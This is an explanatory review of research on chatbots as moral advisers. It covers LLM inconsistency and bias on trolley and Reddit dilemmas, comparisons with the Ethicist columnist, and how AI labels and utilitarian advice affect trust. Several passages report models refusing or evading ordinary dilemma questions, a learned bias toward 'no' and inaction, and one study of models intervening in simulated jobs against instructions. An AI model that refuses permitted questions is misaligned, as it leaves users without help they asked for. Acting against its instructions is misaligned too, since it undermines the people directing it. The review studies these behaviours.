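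Learning that advice came from a chatbot is also different from learning that the chatbot contradicts itself. Each participant saw one fixed answer and could not ask again, so their ready acceptance of it doesn't show that they would have accepted it after seeing ChatGPT argue the opposite. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges evidence that people become careful with AI once they have seen it err. The researchers doubt that users will discover the inconsistency through repeated use, but they did not test this. Other researchers have since run experiments in which users see a contradiction.

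Earlier work by the same team gives some reason to think that a stronger warning would also fail. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) summarises three experiments in which about 1,600 people faced a choice between friendship and duty. In one, participants learned that an algorithm based its advice on the judgments of convicted criminals, yet it influenced them no less than an impartial human adviser did. This is stronger evidence against relying on transparency than the ChatGPT experiment, because participants had an explicit reason to distrust the source. However, the algorithm gave no reasons for its recommendation, and the team later tested separately whether ChatGPT's justifications matter.

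It is uncertain whether these results apply to ordinary life. Nobody in the trolley experiment knew the stranger on the bridge or had to face the consequences of the decision. Someone deciding whether to sell her uncle a laptop at the price she promised knows things about her uncle that ChatGPT does not, which may make her harder to sway. But she also has $100 at stake, so she may readily accept advice that lets her keep the money.

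### A preference for inaction and for "no"

Krügel and colleagues tested ChatGPT when it was two weeks old. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examined later models more systematically and found that their inconsistency followed patterns. It compared the models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) identifies the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

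The models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they usually recommended doing nothing over acting. The difference was large in questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a hated job that does a lot of good. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% when it did not.

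Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Suppose someone is on an important call when her roommate needs help. A model with this bias tends to answer "no" whether she asks if she should leave the call or if she should stay on it, so its advice depends on her wording. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people ask whether they behaved badly, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for humans and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) independently found a preference for "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

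Both biases probably come from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, but the version without fine-tuning did not. Companies commonly fine-tune models on people's ratings of the models' replies. Maier told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect biases like these. A rater who sees only one of the two "no" answers about the roommate could find it sensible.

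### Newer tests

Later tests had mixed results, partly because researchers varied different things. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked GPT-4o 1,000 times, in identical wording, whether to pull the lever in the switch dilemma. It answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7% of the time. In the remaining cases, it evaded the question or refused to answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before replying, answered "yes" 99.2% of the time.

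In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (March 2026), Himmelreich repeated the test on four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 and changed the prompt in three ways. The table shows how often each model approved of pulling the lever.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Should I pull the lever?" | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
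| Dilemma described in full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

GPT-4o's low figures mostly reflect refusals and evasions, which made up 69% of its answers to the original prompt. Himmelreich concludes that all four models favour the utilitarian answer to this dilemma when they do answer. The models agreed less on the bridge dilemma. GPT-4o did not approve of pushing the stranger under any wording, while GPT-4o-mini's approval rose from 7% to 92% when the question was whether pushing is permissible. That change isn't necessarily a contradiction, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. The change in o3-mini's answers is harder to justify. Its approval rose from 2% to 71% when Himmelreich described the dilemma instead of naming it, although most of its answers to the original prompt were refusals.

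*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) found that five more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine out of ten dilemmas. When Madur repeated each question three times, no model's verdict varied on more than 7 of 100 scenarios. The wording test used only ten dilemmas, though, so any one model's true rate of consistency could be about 20 percentage points lower.

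Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined Cheung and colleagues' yes–no bias in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The basic measure is

bias = p₊ − p₋

where p₊ is the probability that a model supports an action when this means answering "yes" (to "do you approve?"), and p₋ is the probability that it supports the same action when this means answering "no" (to "do you oppose?"). A model with a settled opinion scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first, and reasoning moved its score 0.70 closer to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it leaned towards whichever label meant agreeing with the question (0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum). The newer models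 therefore don't all share the bias towards "no", and a model that looks unbiased on one test can fail another.

People asking for personal advice usually get prose rather than a one-word answer. When the models Huang tested gave free-form answers, their decisions largely matched their numerical ratings of the same actions, with a typical correlation of 0.87. This suggests that forcing a one-word answer causes much of the yes–no bias. However, Huang's prompt described both courses of action, whereas users often ask about only one.

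Users also tell the story from their own side. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much this affects verdicts, using 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of disagreement they found when they repeated the question unchanged. Retelling the conflict from another point of view altered 24.3%. These everyday dilemmas are much closer than trolley problems to what people ask chatbots, though the models were about a year old.

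Huang found that inconsistency is greatest in close cases, as did van Nuenen and Sachdeva. This could partly explain why Madur's results are more reassuring than the others, since all five of Madur's models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios when answering without extended reasoning. People probably seek advice more often about close cases than about obvious ones, so averages over many easy dilemmas may overstate the consistency of the advice they receive.

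Models can also be inconsistent when they act instead of advising. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, had nine frontier models make decisions in simulated jobs, such as whether to intervene in a chemical spill against instructions. In the most extreme case, rewording a scenario without changing its facts shifted how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points. These models were acting on their own, which is a different task from discussing a dilemma with a user.

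### What a user can see

A user can notice some of this inconsistency by asking again. If GPT-4o's answers to Pfeffer and colleagues were independent, two people asking the same question, or one person asking it in two separate conversations, would get one "yes" and one "no" about 25% of the time (2 × 0.415 × 0.307). Asking again in the same conversation is a weaker test because the model's input then includes its previous answer.

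Repeating the question won't reveal other inconsistencies. A model that answers "no" to every wording looks perfectly reliable to someone who always uses the same wording. To notice the inconsistency, she would have to ask both whether to keep her promise and whether to break it, and few people who want advice think to do that. She also can't compare her answer with the one she would have received if her uncle had told the story. The Edinburgh students who rated ChatGPT's predictability could judge it only from the answers they had seen.

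Some patterns appear only over many trials. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same prompt nine days apart, and its rate of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%, although the model's version number had not changed. A single user would have noticed nothing unusual. Omission bias is also hard to detect in a single answer, because recommending inaction is often reasonable. The bias is apparent only when a model recommends inaction far more often than people do.

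More consistent advice may be no safer. When ChatGPT argued for either side at random, its effects on different users partly cancelled out. A model that reliably favours inaction, or the utilitarian answer, pushes everyone in the same direction, without contradictions they could notice. Cheung and colleagues did not test how much such biases influence people's decisions. If people respond as they did in the trolley experiment, some will adopt the model's view and believe they would have reached it on their own.

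## ChatGPT compared with a newspaper ethicist

Several research teams have shown people moral advice or judgments written by a GPT model and by a human, and asked which was better.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues gave US adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and an undergraduate wrote the other. The researchers chose the best student answers from a pool of 68 but used GPT-4's first answer every time. The abstract lists a sample of 299 people, but the analysis covers 286.

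Participants compared the passages on ten qualities without knowing who wrote them. On average, they chose GPT-4's passage as more intelligent in about three more pairs than they chose the student's, and as more trustworthy in about one and a half more. They also judged it more virtuous, fair and rational, but no more compassionate. Only seven people suspected that a machine had written any of the passages before the researchers mentioned one. Once participants knew that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified it more than half the time. About 70% cited word choice as a difference, and the same share cited length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324.

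Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues gave GPT-4o a harder test than comparison with philosophy undergraduates on obvious wrongs such as armed robbery. They compared its advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. They saw no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its advantage.

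GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of Appiah's answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that the period covered by the training data partly overlaps with the dates of the columns Dillion and colleagues used. They avoided this problem in their own comparison with Appiah, and also tested what happens when people know which advice came from the AI.

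### GPT-4 and Appiah

Meincke and colleagues began with a pilot in September and October 2023, first reported in the working paper *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023). They had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas that the column had published after the model's release. The 187 participants were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School, and 18 experts in ethics (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some participants rated how useful single replies were, from 1 to 7, while others read both replies to a dilemma and chose the more useful one. None of them knew whether a reply came from GPT-4 or the column.

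GPT-4's replies scored only 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48, so Appiah's could be about a quarter of a point better, or GPT-4's about half a point better. When participants had to choose, they picked GPT-4's reply 57% of the time, a majority that narrowly reached statistical significance (p = 0.035). Most of that preference came from the people recruited online, who chose GPT-4 59.6% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time and the MBA students 51.3%, and neither figure differed significantly from an even split.

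The experts' verdict, which attracts the most attention, rests on the least evidence. One of the 18 experts never responded, and only 11 of the others chose between replies. With so few responses, experts' true rate of preferring GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The pilot gives no sign that experts think less of GPT-4's advice than laypeople do, but it could easily have missed a moderate preference for Appiah.

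Meincke and colleagues submitted their plan for the main experiment to a journal before collecting data. The final analysis included 642 people recruited online, who each considered five of the same dilemmas under one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Advice from "a human expert" or "an AI such as ChatGPT" | 72.6% | 27.4% |
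| The dilemma and both replies, with sources named | Which reply was more useful | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both replies, with sources hidden | Which reply was more useful | 46.3% | 53.7% |

The share choosing the human was 19.4 percentage points lower among people who read the replies labelled with their sources than among people who read only the dilemma (72.6 − 53.2). Hiding the labels lowered it by another 6.9 points (53.2 − 46.3). Both differences were statistically significant in models that allowed for variation between participants and between dilemmas. Reading the labelled replies multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by 2.62 (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 3.35, p < 0.001), and hiding the labels multiplied them by a further 1.38 (1.10 to 1.73, p = 0.005).

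A programming error removed the attention checks that should have followed each dilemma, so some answers probably came from people who barely read the advice. That would make the differences look smaller than they are, though the larger difference also has a more serious problem.

### Choosing an adviser and choosing a text

Meincke and colleagues interpret the 19.4-point drop as a fall in algorithm aversion once people see how good the AI's advice is. But the question also changed, as the table shows. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would rather get advice from, while people who saw the replies said which text was more useful. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain some of the drop. It doesn't affect the 6.9-point difference, because both groups in that comparison answered the same question about the same replies.

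In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns, including The Ethicist. They showed each of 404 participants one question with two unlabelled answers, one from the columnist and one from GPT-4. Participants tended to find GPT-4's answer more helpful, more empathetic and better overall, but 77% said they would want a human to answer a question of their own. In a repeat with 401 people and answers of equal length, participants again preferred GPT-4's answers, and 85% wanted a human.

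People have good reasons to answer the two questions differently. A human adviser can ask what the uncle said when he agreed to buy the laptop, keep the conversation private, and take some responsibility for what she recommends. Comparing two printed replies doesn't show any of this. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that people look for somebody who has suffered and loved. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same split for emotional support. However, Howe and colleagues never told participants which answer was GPT-4's, and they suggest that participants might have become more willing to consult it if they had known.

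In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) had 1,004 Americans read two recommendations for tackling fake news, one by a human expert and one by ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. They then told half the participants which was which. All participants then chose an adviser on another topic, such as global warming, without seeing any advice on it. Among those told the sources, 32% chose the AI, compared with 23% of the rest. The increase depended on participants having liked the AI's text more than the expert's.

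Both groups answered the same question, so experience with the AI's advice does make some people more willing to consult it. But the effect was nine points, less than half the drop Meincke and colleagues found, and two-thirds of the informed group still chose the human. The topics and models differed, so it would be wrong to subtract nine from 19.4 and attribute the rest to the wording. Still, the smaller effect suggests that the drop in the Wharton experiment would have been smaller with one consistent question.

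The wording of the new question can't be the whole explanation, because it should then have favoured the AI in every dilemma. In four of the 20, participants who had read the replies chose the AI less often than those who had read only the dilemma. These four were less emotional than the others (one was about moving unattended gear on a beach), and Appiah had given clear advice where GPT-4 had stayed abstract, so participants seem to have responded to what they read.

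### What an AI label changes

The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that knowing the source matters, but it doesn't show why. Meincke and colleagues call the effect algorithm aversion, but the labels named an expert as well as an AI, so people may have been drawn to the expert as much as put off by the machine. Participants also rated each reply from 1 to 7, which allows a rough check. When the sources were named, the average rating for Appiah's replies rose by about 0.24 points, from 4.94 to 5.18. The average for GPT-4's fell by about 0.15, from 5.05 to 4.90, a change that was not statistically significant. At least as much of the effect seems to come from respect for the expert as from dislike of the AI.

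Studies of personal and health advice have used other labels:

- Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, showed people ChatGPT's advice on a dating problem and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to another online worker.
- Böhm and colleagues gave 1,301 people ChatGPT's advice on personal goals, such as saving money or quitting smoking, and told only some of them that an AI had written it.
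- Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical medical advice under the name of a physician, an AI, or both together.
- Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, attributed health advice to a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, in a survey of 1,502 people in July 2025.

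| Study | AI label compared with | Rating of the advice | Willingness to follow or recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne and Bailey | Online worker | Quality 5.41 against 5.74 (out of 7) | 5.32 against 5.72 (out of 7) |
| Böhm and colleagues | No label | No meaningful difference | No significant difference |
| Reis and colleagues | Physician | Less reliable and less empathetic | Lower |
| Landrum and colleagues (ChatGPT) | Nurse | Credibility 3.21 against 3.53 (out of 5) | 3.22 against 3.36 (out of 4) |

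An AI label lowered ratings of the advice in three of the four studies. Respect for credentials could explain the results for physicians and nurses, but not Osborne and Bailey's, because an anonymous online worker has no credentials. Their participants seem to have rated ChatGPT lower because it is a machine. The topic may be part of the reason. In a separate survey, Osborne and Bailey asked people whether they would prefer advice from an AI (0) or a human (100) on ten subjects. Relationships scored highest, at 81, and only technology scored below 50, at 46. An AI label therefore probably lowers ratings most when the advice is about dating.

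Böhm and colleagues asked people to rate the author and the advice separately. The AI label lowered the author's perceived competence from 5.67 to 5.24 out of 7 when people chose a goal that mattered to them, but ratings of the text did not change. Their data can't rule out a small effect on people's intention to follow the advice. This pattern is plausible for advice on saving money, which readers can assess for themselves. They may be less able to assess advice on a broken promise, and may rely more on who is giving it.

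The content of advice can matter as much as its source. Landrum and colleagues varied whether the advice was intuitive. For example, people with high cholesterol might be told to cut saturated fat (intuitive) or that full-fat dairy is fine if they eat fewer carbohydrates (counterintuitive). Intuitive advice scored 0.34 points higher for credibility, about the same as the nurse's 0.32-point advantage over ChatGPT. In a morally sensitive scenario about a woman deciding whether to freeze her eggs, people again found the nurse's advice more credible, but they found conservative-leaning advice less credible whichever source gave it.

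An AI label does not always have an effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which a plain notice that they were dealing with an AI had no detectable effect compared with no notice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated experts' financial advice above an AI's even when nothing identified the source, apparently because of how each was written.

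In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had 153 people read answers to dilemmas by humans and by GPT-3.5 models, without being told which were which, and guess the source. People agreed less with answers they believed were the AI's, whoever had written them. But in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge, they agreed more with the answers the models had actually written. Distrust of utilitarian advisers may partly explain why people agreed less with answers they thought were the AI's, since participants tended to disagree with answers that weighed costs and benefits, and perhaps expected an AI to reason that way.

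These guesses are weaker evidence of bias than assigned labels, because a reader may guess that a machine wrote an answer because they already dislike it. Meincke and colleagues avoid this problem by randomly choosing who would learn the sources.

Even if readers rate an equally good reply lower because an AI wrote it, they aren't necessarily prejudiced. The source of advice is evidence about its quality, particularly when readers can't completely check the reasoning. Appiah has a reputation to protect and has presumably thought about the case for longer than they have. A reader who knows how inconsistent GPT models can be could reasonably discount a persuasive reply from one, though probably few of the participants had this reason in mind.

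Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could present AI recommendations alongside expert opinions and let people consider the arguments before they learn the sources, though they recognise that this raises questions about manipulation. The benefit would probably be modest, since hiding the source changed about one choice in 14. Lower ratings also do not necessarily mean less influence, because moral advice has proved about as persuasive when attributed to an AI as when attributed to a human.

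### One ethicist and his imitator

Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that readers would compare the quality of the advice and not the style. They also aimed for a similar length, and GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words to Appiah's 343. Without this matching, readers in the hidden-source condition could have recognised the AI, as participants did in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment.

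The result is harder to apply to everyday use because GPT-4 was imitating Appiah, and people who ask ChatGPT about a promise rarely give it a sample of his writing first. The imitation was probably not necessary for GPT-4 to do well, since Howe and colleagues used its default style and readers still preferred that to the columnists' style. But GPT-4 had read many of Appiah's earlier columns, and Terwiesch said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that it "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". If the model also imitated his reasoning, such as which considerations he raises and how firmly he concludes, then the near-tie partly reflects Appiah's skill.

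Appiah is also only one ethicist. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* observes that medical ethicists disagree with each other about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks. Another philosopher might have given different advice on many of the 20 dilemmas, and readers might have liked it more or less. Appiah writes for a newspaper, where a reply has to interest people who don't share the letter writer's problem. A rabbi or a friend answering one person in private would write differently. Howe and colleagues compared ChatGPT with ten advice columns, which covers more advisers, but they were all columnists too.

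Appiah replied to the researchers by email after the study. According to Terwiesch's account in Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its broad training, which had led it to a "cultural average". Terwiesch agreed. The idea is that a model trained on a vast amount of text tends towards opinions that most readers already find reasonable. A philosopher who has thought hard about a case will sometimes reach a conclusion that most readers don't find reasonable.

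Some evidence fits this explanation. Aharoni and colleagues' participants agreed with GPT-4's passages more often than with the students', and agreement was one of its largest advantages. But models don't reproduce the average very accurately. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two GPT models' ratings of 60 situations were highly correlated with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. At least in ratings, GPT-4o exaggerates the common view, since the models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

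Dillion and colleagues used only American raters, and they cite earlier findings that LLMs agree less with non-Western populations. Readers in other countries might like GPT-4o's advice less.

A cultural average could still be good advice. Averaging people's opinions about a case cancels out some of their unrelated mistakes, but it preserves any prejudice they share. In a society that kept slaves, an adviser who always expressed the common view would have been popular but wrong about slavery. Reader ratings would not have revealed the error, because the readers would have shared it.

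### Moral expertise or good prose

Meincke and colleagues say their pilot shows that readers perceive GPT-4's advice as "of expert level quality". They measured usefulness, and in an earlier interview with Knowledge at Wharton they were careful to claim "nothing more". A reply may be useful because it is easy to act on or because it reassures the letter writer. For example, someone who wants permission to sell her laptop for $300 may find a reply useful because it gives her that permission.

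Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected to relying on crowd workers as judges. He told Scientific American that people who read a dilemma quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. It seemed wrong to him to treat their average judgment as more reliable than Appiah's. This is a strong objection to Dillion and colleagues' comparison, which relied on online raters. It applies less to the pilot with academics and clergy, but so few of them took part that the pilot is only weak evidence against it.

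Other studies with professional judges have had mixed results. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 Swedish clinicians, nearly all psychologists, compared GPT-4's replies with those of experts in a newspaper's mental health column. They couldn't tell which were which, and they rated GPT-4 higher for two kinds of empathy and about the same for scientific quality. But *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* reviews an experiment on sleep problems in which laypeople found ChatGPT's answers more helpful than sleep specialists' answers, while professionals found the opposite. Perhaps the professionals noticed mistakes or omissions that laypeople missed. If something similar happens in ethics, laypeople's ratings will overestimate the quality of an AI's advice.

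Good prose probably explains some of the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use word choice to judge what a passage means. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also convince people that the advice is good. Meincke and colleagues' imitation of Appiah removed the most obvious differences in style, but a model can copy a columnist's manner and still write more smoothly or sympathetically than the columnist does.

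Readers of a single reply also can't see faults such as the bias towards inaction that Cheung, Maier and Lieder found. Maier told Dolan that high ratings against an expert ethicist do not mean that a model's advice is "actually more sound". High ratings for Appiah would not show that his advice was sounder either. Nobody in these experiments checked whether he would have given the same advice if the other party to a dispute had written to him.

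People disagree about what counts as moral expertise, and *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) questions whether it exists in a form that machines could have. But some of its likely components, such as treating like cases alike, can be tested. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A reader's opinion of two columns doesn't measure that ability either.

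Researchers could test the effects of argument and writing style separately. An editor could rewrite Appiah's arguments in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's arguments in Appiah's, and readers could compare all four versions without knowing the sources. If readers preferred GPT-4's style regardless of the argument, the earlier ratings would mostly reflect good writing. If they preferred GPT-4's arguments in either style, they would be responding to its reasons, but a panel of ethicists would still have to judge whether those reasons were good.

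## Whether the adviser shares the user's values

People may also judge an adviser by its moral principles. Suppose Janet has arranged to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is housebound after an operation and feels lonely. A utilitarian adviser would tell Janet to build the houses, because that would make more people happier. A deontological adviser would tell her to stay with her mother, because people have special duties to those close to them. Someone who puts family first might distrust the utilitarian adviser, even if both advisers had the facts right and wrote equally well.

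Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies in the UK to find out how an adviser's principles affect trust, and whether it matters if the adviser is a human or an AI. The studies, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, used Janet's dilemma and some grimmer ones.

### Trust in utilitarian advisers

In the first study, 1,008 people read about either human experts or AI systems that give moral advice. Each person considered two life-and-death dilemmas, said what should be done, and then read an adviser's recommendation. In one dilemma, someone must decide whether to smother a baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding the people hiding in a cellar. The utilitarian adviser recommended killing the baby because this "would bring about better consequences overall", while the deontological adviser said that "killing people is just wrong". The arguments were the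 same whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

Participants trusted the AI less than the human, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and blamed people more for following its advice than for following the human's. The difference in trust was small, with standardised coefficients between 0.12 and 0.32 across the first two studies. AI advisers still tended to score above the midpoint of the trust scale.

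Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in dilemmas where a death is the means of saving others, like the baby's death in the cellar. They trusted these advisers more when the death is a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one. Participants' own opinions explain much of this difference, since 70% favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect, but only 42% when it was the means.

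Myers and Everett then controlled for how much each participant agreed with the advice. Deontological advisers now had a slight advantage in both kinds of dilemma. The standardised coefficient was 0.09 for the type of advice, compared with 0.48 to 0.58 for agreement.

The second study, with 1,030 people, kept the dilemmas about killing as a means and added two about helping. One was Janet's, and in the other a father chooses between giving money to a malaria charity and helping to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Only 22% of participants favoured the utilitarian option in these two dilemmas, and participants trusted the utilitarian advisers less. This difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. People seem to have distrusted the adviser who sent Janet away because they disagreed with the recommendation, rather than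 because they dislike impartial advisers in general. Most personal questions are closer to Janet's dilemma than to the one in the cellar, so for most users, agreeing with the advice probably matters more than the moral theory behind it.

In the dilemmas about killing, people still trusted utilitarian advisers less after the researchers controlled for agreement, and this penalty was larger for human advisers than for AIs. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could be useful for raising options that a human adviser would avoid for fear of looking callous. Their suggestion is based on one interaction (p = 0.019) that the first study did not find.

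Other researchers have found exceptions to the distrust of utilitarians. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, point out that earlier researchers used a narrow set of dilemmas and did not test whether features such as the risk of death change the result. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) compared human and robot advisers who recommended either acting or doing nothing. Participants rated the advisers who recommended action as more morally trustworthy (4.4 against 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 7). They also rated the robot as more capable than the human when both recommended action. If the same holds for chatbots, the bias towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in LLMs could make people trust them somewhat less.

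Myers and Everett measured trust with a single question about how trustworthy the adviser was. They described AI advisers in general terms and avoided any resemblance to ChatGPT so that participants would not think too much about current chatbots. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for two years has much more information for judging their adviser than these participants had.

### Expecting to disagree next time

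Participants in the first two studies also said whether they expected the adviser to agree with them on a different moral problem. Agreeing with a human adviser raised this expectation more than agreeing with an AI did. The effect was small (standardised coefficients of 0.10 and 0.19), but Myers and Everett take it as a sign that people see good advice from an AI as more of a fluke.

That caution is partly reasonable. Chatbots' moral advice has been inconsistent, so a user's agreement with one answer is limited evidence that they will agree with the next.

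People might expect to disagree with an AI in future because they think it is erratic, or because they think it is reliably utilitarian. Two further studies tested these explanations. In the larger one, 377 participants saw how four advisers responded to a dilemma and two variations on it. In the original dilemma, an armed man tells James to kill one colleague, or the man will blow up five others. One variation replaced James with Julie, and the other raised the number of people at risk from five to about 1,000.

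The first adviser always recommended killing the colleague and the second never did. The third recommended it only when 1,000 lives were at stake, and the fourth only when the person deciding was a woman. Participants trusted the adviser who never recommended killing most, and the one whose advice depended on the decider's gender least. They were then told that at least one adviser was an AI, and 48.5% chose the one who always recommended killing as the most likely, about twice what random guessing would produce.

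These participants apparently thought an AI was more likely to be rigid than erratic. The smaller study had 189 participants and no consistently utilitarian adviser, and people there thought the erratic adviser was the most likely to be an AI, so there is some evidence for both expectations. Myers and Everett also conclude that people trust consistent advisers more than those who change their minds for a good reason. Their data only partly support this, because the adviser who always recommended killing did not earn significantly more trust than the one who recommended it only to save 1,000 people.

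The common belief that AI is utilitarian is only partly correct, as Himmelreich's results for the bridge dilemma suggest. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 moral scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet and found that the models' judgments varied with the context. Users who expect a utilitarian answer from a chatbot may be pleasantly surprised by a deontological one, though people in the UK studies trusted surprising advice less.

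### Less trust but similar influence

Myers and Everett called for research in other countries. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who also trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Participants still tended to shift their moral judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. The lower trust in AI is therefore not limited to Britain, but the result is an average, so people in some of the countries could trust AI advisers as much as human ones.

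In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found a similar pattern across four studies, in which advice from an AI was about as persuasive as advice from a human. In the fourth, participants made a moral decision, read advice and decided again. They changed their minds more often when the advice opposed their first choice, especially if they had initially favoured sacrificing someone. So deontological advice seems to have had more effect than utilitarian advice here too. People who found the advice helpful were more likely to revise their decisions.

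This asymmetry does not seem specific to machines, since Bostyn and Roets reported in 2017 that people conform to deontological majorities but not to utilitarian ones. Perhaps someone who has reluctantly decided to sacrifice a person welcomes a reason not to. A simpler possible explanation is that deontological advice has more people to convert when most participants begin by favouring the sacrifice, as 70% did in the British side-effect dilemmas.

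People can distrust an adviser and still move towards its advice, perhaps because they find the argument convincing and don't care who made it. Some comments in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers on military decisions, fit this explanation. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody with a robot adviser said they had followed it out of faith in the robot. Those who accepted its recommendation gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. But the participants in the trolley experiment badly underestimated ChatGPT's influence on them, so people's own accounts of why they accepted advice are not very reliable.

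### Matching tone to severity

Users cannot inspect a chatbot's values directly, so they may infer them from its tone. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. They had 447 people in China chat with a custom chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was warm and supportive and used emojis with some participants, and was formal, logical and efficient with others. It then gave a scripted utilitarian or deontological answer to a moral dilemma that involved either a risk of death or some lesser harm.

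Tone alone had little effect on whether people thought the chatbot could make moral choices or feel concern for others. In the less serious dilemmas, participants tended to see the warm chatbot as more concerned and more trustworthy. In the life-and-death dilemmas, they saw the formal chatbot as more concerned and more capable of moral choice, particularly when it gave utilitarian advice. Zhang concludes that trust depends on "whether its communication style fits the moral situation".

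Participants also thought the chatbot showed slightly more moral emotion when it accepted harm to one person to save several. Zhang suggests that they saw the recommendation as concern for saving lives. This does not necessarily contradict the British evidence that people distrust advisers who recommend such sacrifices, because someone can think an adviser cares about the people it would save and still not trust it with the life of the person it would sacrifice.

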